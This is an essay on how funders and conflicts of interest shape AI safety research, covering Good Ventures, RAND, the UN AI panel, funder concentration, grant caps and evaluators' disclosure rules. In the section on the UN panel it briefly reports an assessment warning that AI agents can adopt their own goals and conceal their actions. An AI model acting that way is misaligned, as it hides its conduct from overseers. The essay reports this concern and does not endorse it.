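Philanthropic influence is easiest to see in which questions get funded. In June 2024 Berger announced that Good Ventures would stop funding several causes that had made up less than 5% of Open Philanthropy's annual grants. They included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally. Moskovitz said the couple had limited time and energy to defend unpopular grants and did not want every controversy attached to them.

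Good Ventures could reasonably decline grants it would have to answer for, but the researchers lost their main sponsor because of what they studied or whom they associated with, not because their work had got worse. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the withdrawal went beyond the announced list and that grantees would start to avoid anything that might embarrass the donors. His account of how influence spreads is plausible, but such avoidance leaves little evidence, and he had lost funding himself.

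Coefficient Giving has since acknowledged, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, that Good Ventures turns down some outstanding opportunities, such as conservative groups working on AI policy. It says the grants it can recommend to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If that is right, the couple's preferences leave a good deal of valuable work unfunded. But the estimate comes from an appeal for new donors, and it partly reflects the value to grantees of having more than one funder.

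The abandoned subjects still receive funding. Longview now has a fund for work on digital minds, and Macroscopic Ventures supports research on AI welfare. Lightcone also survived; it appealed to the public for money in late 2024 and had other donors, including Tallinn's fund. In 2026 Habryka announced a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, with Moskovitz among its first donors.

Of the AI safety organisations discussed here, Lightcone comes closest to passing the third test, whether an organisation survives its sponsor's displeasure. It lost a major sponsor, kept operating, and went on criticising that sponsor. It is an imperfect example because it is mainly a forum and community organisation, and the donors objected more to being associated with it than to any research finding.

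### The grants to RAND

In December 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order included a requirement that RAND researchers had favoured, that companies report to the government on their most powerful models. Critics thought a billionaire's worries about AI catastrophe had influenced federal policy through an institution that officials trusted as neutral. That month, leaders of the House science committee from both parties also warned the government's standards agency about the quality of research from the AI safety community.

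RAND replied that its job was to study important subjects and share its expertise with policymakers. Its president, Jason Matheny, had told staff that national security agencies were concerned about catastrophic AI risks and had asked RAND to analyze them.

The grants and RAND's part in the order are well documented, but there is no good evidence that the grants changed RAND's advice. Matheny had worried about such risks long before he joined RAND in 2022, and had earlier founded a research center at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. The funder seems to have backed someone who already agreed with it, much as drug companies backed Joel Morganroth. The money still mattered, because it paid for more staff and publications promoting those views than there would otherwise have been. The grants made up only around 4% of RAND's revenue, but probably funded a much larger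 share of its work on AI.

In January 2024, RAND reported an experiment in which small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use a large language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. RAND cautioned that later models might do better, and the result is little evidence about the models of 2026. But it was inconvenient for many of the field's funders, who were warning about this danger at the time, so it is fairly good evidence on the second test.

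The grants continued after the criticism. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year Coefficient Giving still listed RAND as a grantee for research on controls built into AI chips and on protecting models from theft.

### The UN panel

A dispute in September 2026 involved similar donors but a body with more formal authority, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created the 40-expert panel to assess AI for all governments. An investigation by Ahmed found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

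One such tie was already public. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, also leads LawZero, a non-profit launched in 2025 to build safer AI systems. Its first donors included Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy.

According to the UN's *FAQ*, panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The UN cannot review or approve the panel's findings. These rules protect the panel from the UN itself, but they do not settle what happens after a member discloses a conflict, such as whether the member must stay out of the work concerned.

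Two publications had raised this weakness before Ahmed's article. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* criticized the founding resolution for not establishing how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate panel, member governments decide those rules, including the rules on conflicts of interest. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it secured its independence. The panel had named its funders without giving amounts, and Tucker and colleagues argued that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence.

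The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI showed no sign of protecting the companies. Four days before Ahmed's article, it published its assessment of the Hugging Face breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), which reports that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked at OpenAI. The assessment also raises a "more insidious and grave concern", that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. That criticism applies to methods used across the industry, so it is awkward for Anthropic's shareholders as well as OpenAI's.

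### Would grantees criticise Anthropic?

The panel's brief also shows why the second test is hard to apply in this field. Many of the donors have conflicting interests. They gain as investors if AI companies prosper and the public trusts them, but they give money because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. A warning about dangerous AI may lower the value of their shares and still be what they hoped their grants would produce.

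Criticism of OpenAI by a grantee of Anthropic's early investors is even weaker evidence, since the two companies are rivals. Criticism of Anthropic is more informative. In May 2025, just after Anthropic released a new model, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out publicly that the company had weakened its security commitments shortly before the release, so that they no longer covered some employees with extensive access to its systems. Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood the $36 million six months later. Redwood evidently kept its main funder's support despite the criticism, though Greenblatt made it in an online comment and not in a Redwood report.

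The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, grades AI companies on safety. In July 2025 it gave no company, including Anthropic, more than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. But it gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, which the company could use in its favour.

The donors' beliefs may influence research more than their shares do. A finding that the risk of AI catastrophe is small, or that the research they have paid for does little to reduce it, could embarrass them more than criticism of Anthropic would. RAND's biological attack study is a limited example of a finding of low risk, because it tested only one danger, with early models. Someone who doubted the whole case for AI safety would probably not apply to these funders, and a grantmaker could reasonably reject such an applicant as a poor fit.

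There is no well-documented case of a philanthropic funder cutting off a grantee for an unwelcome finding about AI. This is only weak evidence that funders have no influence. There are so few grantmakers that researchers can learn what their funders believe without being told, and they may never apply for grants to do work those funders would dislike, which would leave no evidence.

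## Would more funders make AI safety research more independent?

A second funder as large as Coefficient Giving would probably make AI safety research more independent, because an organisation that lost one funder's support could turn to the other. Adding many small funders would help much less. Today's funders share donors, investments and advisers, so the field has fewer separate sources of money than it appears to. A year's costs in the bank may protect a single research organisation better than several new donors would.

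### Two large funders or one twice as big

People who expect to get rich from AI shares could double Coefficient Giving's budget or use the same money to build a second funder of equal size with its own staff. The second funder would probably be better, although it would start with less experience.

The most obvious reason more funders would make research more independent is that a grantee rejected or dropped by one could turn to another. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Replacing that would take more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the sixth-largest funder, expects to give this year. Small funders can keep a few researchers employed, but most could not support an organisation of that size.

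A second funder would also support some of the good proposals that the first wrongly rejected. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 40% of good proposals. If their errors are independent, two funders will both reject 16% of good proposals, and three will all reject about 6%. If the others copy the first one's decisions, the figure stays at 40%. Coefficient Giving has said it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, was already funding some of that research.

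The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects, such as research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. If each of three independent funders has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing such a project, the chance that at least one will do so is about 14%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Funders can reduce the risk by discussing projects with each other before they pay, but then their judgements become less independent. Having a few large funders that consult each other on risky grants seems a reasonable compromise.

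Criticising a funder should also be less risky when it isn't the only one. Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, largely accepts this. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), he conceded that, based on Oliver Habryka's account of how people felt, his decisions had had an unintended "chilling effect". He also wrote that having Good Ventures as the sole funder hindered diversification and created other problems.

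A second funder protects grantees only if its money lasts. Moskovitz had thought a second large funder was emerging when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began giving money away. But FTX's collapse in 2022 hurt non-profits that had counted on promised grants, some of which they had to return, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026).

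### How many funders the field has in effect

A simple count of funders is misleading when one is much larger than the rest. A better measure is the effective number of funders,

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each s is one funder's share of the total. Four equal funders give N = 4. If one of the four supplies nearly all the money, N is close to 1.

The four largest funders in the earlier table are projected to give $1 billion, $350 million, $250 million and $100 million in 2026, or about 59%, 21%, 15% and 6% of their combined total. The squares of those shares add up to 0.41, so N is about 2.4.

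Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has a longer and newer list. Manifund is a website where researchers post proposals and donors fund them. The November list has 13 funders, including Manifund, and puts Longview's 2026 giving at $200 million instead of $350 million. The effective number of funders on the full list is N = 3.0. With the same figures, N for the original four is 2.2, so adding nine funders with about $300 million between them raises the effective number by about 0.8.

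Some of that money appears in the list twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants. AISTOF makes some grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund is spending about $2 million through Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new programme. Removing about $16 million for these overlaps leaves a total of $1.84 billion and hardly changes N. Regrouping the donors changes it a good deal more:

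| Grouping of the 2026 money | Effective number |
|---|---|
| All 13 funders as listed | 3.0 |
| Overlaps removed | 3.0 |
| Gifts by Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn through shared programmes credited to them | 2.8 |
| Early Anthropic investors also treated as one funder | 2.2 |
| OpenAI Foundation added to that group | 1.6 |
| Longview's donors added as well | 1.2 |

The figure of 2.8 is based mostly on published amounts. Manifund reports that Moskovitz is providing $29 million and Tallinn $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year. The figure also depends on the assumptions that all of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, that Coefficient Giving funds all of BlueDot's grants, and that Moskovitz and Tallinn kept their tentative pledges to Lightcone Commons of about $5 million and $10 million.

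The lower figures depend on stronger assumptions. The early Anthropic investors in the table are Moskovitz, Tallinn, Schmidt and Macroscopic Ventures, who all joined the round that Anthropic (2021) announced. FTX would have added little funding from outside Anthropic's investors, since its chief executive led the next round, as Anthropic reported. Counting the early investors as one funder assumes that a shared investment gives them a shared view of what to fund, which probably exaggerates their agreement. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could cost Anthropic money. Adding the OpenAI Foundation assumes that rival companies' shareholders have a common interest in high prices for AI shares. The last row is a worst case, because it assumes that Longview's largely unnamed donors share that interest too.

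The relevant figure depends on what a researcher wants to say. For someone who has offended Moskovitz personally, the effective number of funders is about 2.8, while for someone investigating Anthropic it may be nearer 2.2. A researcher who thinks the danger of AI catastrophe is small would probably find even fewer separate funders, because nearly every funder on the list gives out of concern about AI's dangers.

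With overlaps removed, giving another $1 billion to Coefficient Giving would lower the effective number of funders to 1.9. Using the money to create a second funder of equal size would raise it to 3.8.

### Donors who take the same advice

The effective number of funders also depends on who makes the decisions. If a thousand Anthropic employees gave through Coefficient Giving, the field would have a thousand more donors but no new grantmaker. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization more than doubled the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures. That makes it less dependent on Moskovitz, which is useful, but it doesn't give rejected applicants another grantmaker to apply to.

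Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, suggests that new donors will correct Coefficient's blind spots only if they do not let it decide for them. Even donors who decide for themselves might make similar choices. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's employees share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so their separate gifts will tend to favour the same kinds of work. The essay also gives a fair counterargument, that employees of drug companies donate to groups critical of the industry. Nobody will know how much Anthropic's employees agree on what to fund until they have given away more money.

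Existing funders already share people. AISTOF's founder, JueYan Zhang, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, whose former head moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. Funders also recommend the same organisations. Forethought told donors in its *2025 Fundraiser* that both Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated and endorsed it. A donor who treats these endorsements as independent could be counting one opinion twice, although Forethought may be good and the two funders may have judged it separately.

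A dominant funder may also affect whether alternatives appear. Habryka wrote in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* that Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged him from building programmes for other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and had declined to pay for them. One commenter pointed out that Tallinn was already supporting such work, and that money from Open Philanthropy would have made the work less independent of Open Philanthropy. Habryka agreed that the refusal to pay was "not a crazy decision", but he objected more to the discouragement.

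### The arithmetic of replacing a dominant funder

Coefficient Giving supplies about 54% of the money on the list, after overlaps are removed. It therefore also supplies about 54% of what the average grantee receives from these funders, when grantees are weighted by the amount they receive. One organisation can reduce the share of its funding that comes from Coefficient Giving by finding other donors, but that share will then rise at another organisation unless the other funders give more in total or Coefficient Giving gives less.

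This limits what a general cap could achieve. If no grantee may take more than a share c of its income from Coefficient Giving, and the other funders give a total of M, then the most that Coefficient Giving can give is

c × M / (1 − c).

The other funders expect to give about $836 million this year. If Coefficient Giving capped its share of each grantee's income at 50%, it could give $836 million and would have to hold back $164 million. With a 20% cap, it could give only $209 million and would have to hold back almost $800 million, unless the others raised their giving to $4 billion. These figures assume that the others would support all the same organisations and that grantees have no income from governments or customers. A 50% cap would hold back much less money, but few organisations could lose half their income without serious cuts. A 20% cap would protect them far better but stop a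 great deal of research.

Duplicated overheads seem to be a smaller problem. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving moves about $13 million for each of its staff working on AI safety, and Longview about $11 million. Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% on top of their grants. Good grantmakers are harder to find than money for overheads, so a new funder would have to hire them away from other funders or train its own.

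Less experienced grantmakers may also vet proposals less well. AISTOF has made more than 150 grants since 2023 with about one full-time member of staff. This keeps its costs low and its decisions quick, but limits how closely it can check applicants. Large funders do not always vet slowly and carefully either. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics and AI safety institute 12 days after first discussing it.

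### Caps and matching grants

GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends them to donors, set a limit on its funding from Good Ventures, its partner in the joint project that became Open Philanthropy. GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) explained that if Good Ventures paid too much of GiveWell's costs, GiveWell could not survive a serious disagreement with it without large cuts. GiveWell planned to estimate what it would spend without a relationship with Good Ventures, and to raise about 80% of that from other people. Good Ventures could still pay the full cost of temporary projects that GiveWell could drop after a split. This distinction seems sensible because it limits dependence where losing the money would do the most damage.

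GiveWell had let Good Ventures pay for at most 20% of its operating budget, but by 2015 their joint project, Open Philanthropy, had grown to about half of that budget. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) allowed Good Ventures to pay for 50% of that half, which raised the overall limit to about 35%. Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation in June 2017, and an update that December still gave GiveWell's limit as 20% (GiveWell, 2017). GiveWell kept this low cap partly because the work that relied most on Good Ventures had moved to the new organisation.

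The cap also leaves out money that passes through GiveWell to the charities it recommends. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $1 billion for those charities. If it later withdrew, GiveWell could still pay its staff but would have much less money to direct. In *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, one contributor suggested that donors also support rival evaluators.

A cap mainly weakens a sponsor's threat to close an organisation. Funders can still steer a whole field towards the questions they prefer. A cap can also leave good work short of money, and Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, argues that the risk to a charity's independence should be judged case by case. That approach would suit AI safety too, because an organisation that evaluates AI companies needs a cap more than an organisation that trains students does.

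Matching grants give other donors a reason to help an organisation stay under its cap on the share of its budget that any one funder supplies. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. If a grantee sets the cap at half, each dollar from elsewhere lets the funder add another dollar. If the cap is 20%, the funder can add only 25 cents. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches, and Tallinn made his $10 million for Lightcone Commons conditional on $10 million from others.

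Matching brings in more donors but can make an organisation's income less secure, because losing an outside donor may also mean losing the match. The large funder also chooses which organisations to match, so matching doesn't provide a second opinion on which ones deserve support. The Astralis Foundation instead pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. That reduces the influence of any one donor and of the companies, but Astralis's grantees still depend on the judgement of one small team.

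### Letting other people choose the grants

Under regranting, a donor gives other people a budget and lets them decide how to spend it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 of these people, called Speculators. Each can approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000 in grants, so together they control about $20 million. Regranting is the most direct way to stop one office's opinions from determining which questions get studied, provided that the donor cannot overrule the choices.

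In the fund's main round this year, part-time evaluators recommended grants, but the donors made the final decisions. According to Manifund, the head of the company that runs the process acknowledged that the company had not forwarded some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. In October the fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, because it found some of his public statements objectionable. The donors could stop this grant because it still needed their approval, but he had already received a Speculation Grant. The dispute was not about a research finding, but donors could use the same power against a researcher whose findings they disliked.

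With regranting, the donor still decides who gets a budget and whether to renew it. A donor could choose 40 people with the same outlook and still get much the same grants. Donors who want regranting to produce different decisions should recruit some regrantors who doubt their views and commit the money for several years.

### Long grants, reserves and endowments

An unrestricted grant lets an organisation choose its own questions, and a multi-year grant lets it publish an unwelcome finding without immediately risking its income. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million of general support over three years. This September Coefficient Giving announced a three-year renewal of $68 million for Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath test.

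A long grant can also increase dependence. Coefficient Giving says the renewal is more than double its previous four years of support for Epoch, so its annual support rose from at most $8.5 million to about $23 million. The grant gives Epoch more security for three years, but Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and will have many more salaries to pay when the grant ends. Fear of non-renewal is likely to return in the last year, when Epoch has to decide what to publish while asking for more money.

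A reserve would ease that problem. If Epoch spent the grant at $17 million a year instead of $23 million, it would finish the third year with enough left for a fourth. Frank Stanton wanted RAND to have the same thing, enough for a "solid year" without government money. But Epoch would grow more slowly, and Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to spend more because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A funder that wanted both growth and independence could pay for the reserve separately. The money would have to belong to the organisation that might need it, since RAND's other income did not save its New York institute.

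Another option is an exit payment. Jonathan Kaufelt, a reader of GiveWell's 2013 post, suggested that Good Ventures guarantee GiveWell a fixed sum for several years if the two organisations fell out. GiveWell replied that this would only partly solve the problem, would cost Good Ventures much more, and would not keep GiveWell accountable to many donors. The last objection matters less for a research organisation that doesn't advise the public on where to give. In the simplest version, the funder would pay whenever it declined to renew its funding, so nobody would have to prove that a disagreement was the cause.

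An endowment gives the strongest protection, because the donor cannot take it back and the organisation can spend the income on questions no funder wants answered. It doesn't change who works there or give them access to a company's models. It is also expensive. At an annual payout of 5%, Epoch would need about $450 million to replace Coefficient Giving's support permanently. If that endowment were held in AI shares, Epoch's budget would still depend on the companies it studies. Across the field, $1 billion in endowments would provide about $50 million a year, less than 3% of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. The same $1 billion could instead give a year's reserve to organisations that together spend $1 billion a year.

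## Does disclosing conflicts of interest reduce bias?

A research body that can't find a second large funder or save enough to cover a year's costs can still tell readers who funds it. Disclosure costs almost nothing, which is probably why journals, universities and AI evaluators all use it. It could reduce bias in three ways. Advisers who reveal a conflict of interest might give more careful advice, readers who learn of the conflict might discount what they are told, and people who know they will have to reveal a tie might avoid forming it. Experiments suggest that disclosure can instead make advisers less careful, and that readers don't reliably discount the advice. The third effect looks more promising, but researchers have studied it less.

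### What advisers do after they disclose

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars, seeing each jar briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Before answering, each estimator read a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In the second group, only some of the estimators were told that their advisers earned more for high guesses.

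| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest left the advisers with more money and the estimators with less. The conflict raised the advice by $3.68, and disclosing it raised the advice by another $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict went $6.02 below the advice, compared with $2.27 below it when the adviser had no conflict. That extra $3.75 offset only about half of the $7.68 that the advisers had added.

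Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect clients to discount their advice can exaggerate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed a conflict, because clients can no longer complain of being misled.

Later experiments have not settled how general the result is. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the exaggeration again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Ismayilov and Potters (2013) ran a different advice game and reported the result in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers of a duty to put the client first, as in medicine, and more biased when it did not.

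A researcher with a reputation to protect is probably more like the doctors Sah studied than the students guessing at coins, so we should not expect evaluators to exaggerate merely because they have disclosed their funders. But all of these experiments involve advisers who know which answer pays. Joel Morganroth sincerely believed in the heart drugs he tested, so disclosure could not have prompted him to correct a bias he did not think he had.

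Disclosure can also put pressure on people to follow the advice they receive. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advisers less after hearing of a conflict but became more likely to follow their advice, because refusing it would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when people could decide in private. Someone reading a published report does not face this pressure, but an official who takes regular briefings from the same few analysts might.

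### Whether readers discount what they read

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent 503 American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no one as the funder. Physicians' odds of rating a trial as highly rigorous were 37% lower when the summary named a company than when it named no funder. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as when it named the NIH.

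So physicians do discount industry trials, at least on paper, but they discounted well-designed trials about as much as poor ones. Some discount is justified if sponsored trials tend to make the product look better than it is. However, a funding statement doesn't show whether a particular trial is biased or by how much, so readers have to guess, and a company that pays for an excellent trial gets little credit for it.

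A larger experiment, run during real peer review, found no evidence that reviewers gave manuscripts lower scores when they knew about the authors' conflicts of interest. From 2014 to 2018, John and colleagues (2019, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*) worked with the journal Annals of Emergency Medicine to randomly assign 838 reviewers, who assessed 1,480 manuscripts, either to see the authors' full disclosure forms or not to see them. Reviewers who saw the forms gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. For manuscripts whose authors had conflicts, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, a difference of 0.11 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.26), so disclosure lowered these scores by very little, if at all.

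The results may differ because Kesselheim's physicians had only a short summary, in which the funder was one of the few things to go on, while John's reviewers had the whole manuscript. The reviewers didn't use the disclosures, perhaps because they thought, reasonably enough, that a study's methods matter more than who paid for it. In drug research this would be a mistake, because Lundh and colleagues found in their Cochrane review that sponsored trials look as sound as others on most of the usual measures of quality.

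I put more weight on the trial with reviewers because they were making real decisions, though it covers only one journal. Based on that trial, adding a disclosure form to a report that already fully describes its methods may change experts' judgement very little.

### Whether disclosure deters the conflict itself

In most of these experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn down the payment that created it, and their advice was then less biased. They seem to have wanted to be able to say that they had no conflict.

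*Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviewed research on disclosure rules in several fields. It concluded that the rules often have little effect on the people who receive the information but do change how the disclosers behave, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. For example, a restaurant that must post its hygiene grade may clean its kitchen even if few diners read the notice.

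Disclosure can deter people only from ties they can avoid. An AI evaluator can refuse a donation from a company's employee, but it needs the company's permission to study an unreleased model.

### Registering trials in advance

Trial registration also makes research more transparent, but it constrains researchers too. Before enrolling patients, they enter the trial in a public register and name the primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. If the treatment fails on that outcome, they can't easily present some other improvement as the result they had been looking for.

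*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when compulsory trial registration took hold, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Yet 12 of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after the trial, they could have reported many of those as successes.

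The drop is much larger than any effect of disclosure in an experiment, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things also changed. Ordinary heart treatment had improved, so a new drug had less room to help. Earlier researchers may have already found the treatments with large benefits, and journals were tightening their reporting standards in the same years. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that later trials more often compared the treatment with an active one instead of a placebo, but they had no comparison group of similar trials that stayed unregistered after 2000.

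A comparison from psychology avoids the problem of timing. In a format called a registered report, a journal accepts a study based on its question and method, before anyone has results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary articles. Authors choose the format and may choose it for riskier ideas, so this isn't a clean experiment either. But the two comparisons have different weaknesses and results in the same direction, so committing to a method in advance seems likely to reduce selective reporting.

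It is less clear that registration reduces sponsor influence in particular. The heart trials had a government funder, and those with a company as co-sponsor were no more likely to report a benefit. Researchers also want positive results to advance their own careers. And registration still leaves the sponsor free to choose the question, the rival treatment and the dose. But it does limit one way sponsors affect published results, and it works even if readers ignore who funded the trial. Before testing a model, AI evaluators could similarly publish which tests they will run and what results would count as dangerous.

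### The rules that AI evaluators have set themselves

Outside organisations that test AI models have mostly adopted disclosure rules, along with a few prohibitions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published their common standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), in December 2025. The evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Staff of METR, another evaluator, contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore helped write the rules they must follow, which is common in young professions but is a reason to check the rules for gaps.

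Most of AEF-1 concerns the conditions under which evaluators work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as, at least, open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The standard also has three main requirements on conflicts of interest. The company that provides the system may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially (section 2.2). The evaluator must publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy (2.3) and disclose the potential conflicts that bear on each evaluation (2.4), with the help of a checklist that covers particular kinds of conflict.

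The policies that evaluators have published under this standard differ most over money.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, has the strictest rule on who may fund it. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses significant free computing on the companies' models. It tries to remove conflicts of interest among its staff and discloses those that remain. To decide whether a conflict matters, staff write it down in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the description would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

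This reasonable-person test is broader than a checklist because it covers friendships and job prospects as well as shares. But METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider, and they are likely to imagine one who trusts METR. METR could easily fix this by asking a few real outsiders. The test also measures trust rather than bias, so a tie that wouldn't bother outsiders could still affect the result.

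Transluce, which evaluates AI systems and builds tools for examining them, accepts money that METR would refuse. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their own holdings. The companies themselves gave nothing. The policy allows Transluce to charge developers for evaluations if it discloses that it has done so, but by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. Transluce refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control, and it holds no shares in AI developers. It also bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems.

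Disclosure should produce figures as specific as the 38%, but few research bodies publish them. A reader of a Transluce report on Anthropic's Claude models learns that nearly a third of Transluce's income came from Anthropic employees, who probably own shares in the company but may also have given because they want their employer watched closely. It is hard to know whether the reader should therefore trust the report a little less, a lot less or no less. Oostrom's study of psychiatric drugs provides an average bias that readers could subtract, but nobody has measured one for AI evaluations.

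The figure also depends on how Transluce defines a developer employee, which is someone who worked for the developer at the time of the gift. An engineer who left Anthropic in the spring with a large shareholding and donated in the summer would not appear in the 38%. This omission could become substantial as more employees of AI companies become rich enough to leave.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asks companies to pay a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also recuses staff with a financial interest in the company concerned. An open fee for defined work arguably creates less of a conflict of interest than a large gift, since both sides know what it buys,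 but Apollo still has an interest in winning the next contract.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the Forum's twelve members are too closely tied to the AI industry to count as independent. He wrote that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and oil investors' foundations funded the evaluators. People involved with the Forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He responded on 3 December 2026 with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, in which he goes through the standard looking for loopholes.

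Bak-Coleman's best point is about the checklist's employment question, which is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well, and PNAS goes back 48 months. One of his examples is a METR researcher who worked on a report assessing OpenAI soon after leaving the company. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.

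Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also requires that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which could be read broadly to include job talks. METR seems to have read it that way, since Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures. METR therefore disclosed more than the checklist required. But a less scrupulous evaluator could fill in the checklist honestly and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Adding one question with a time limit would fix this.

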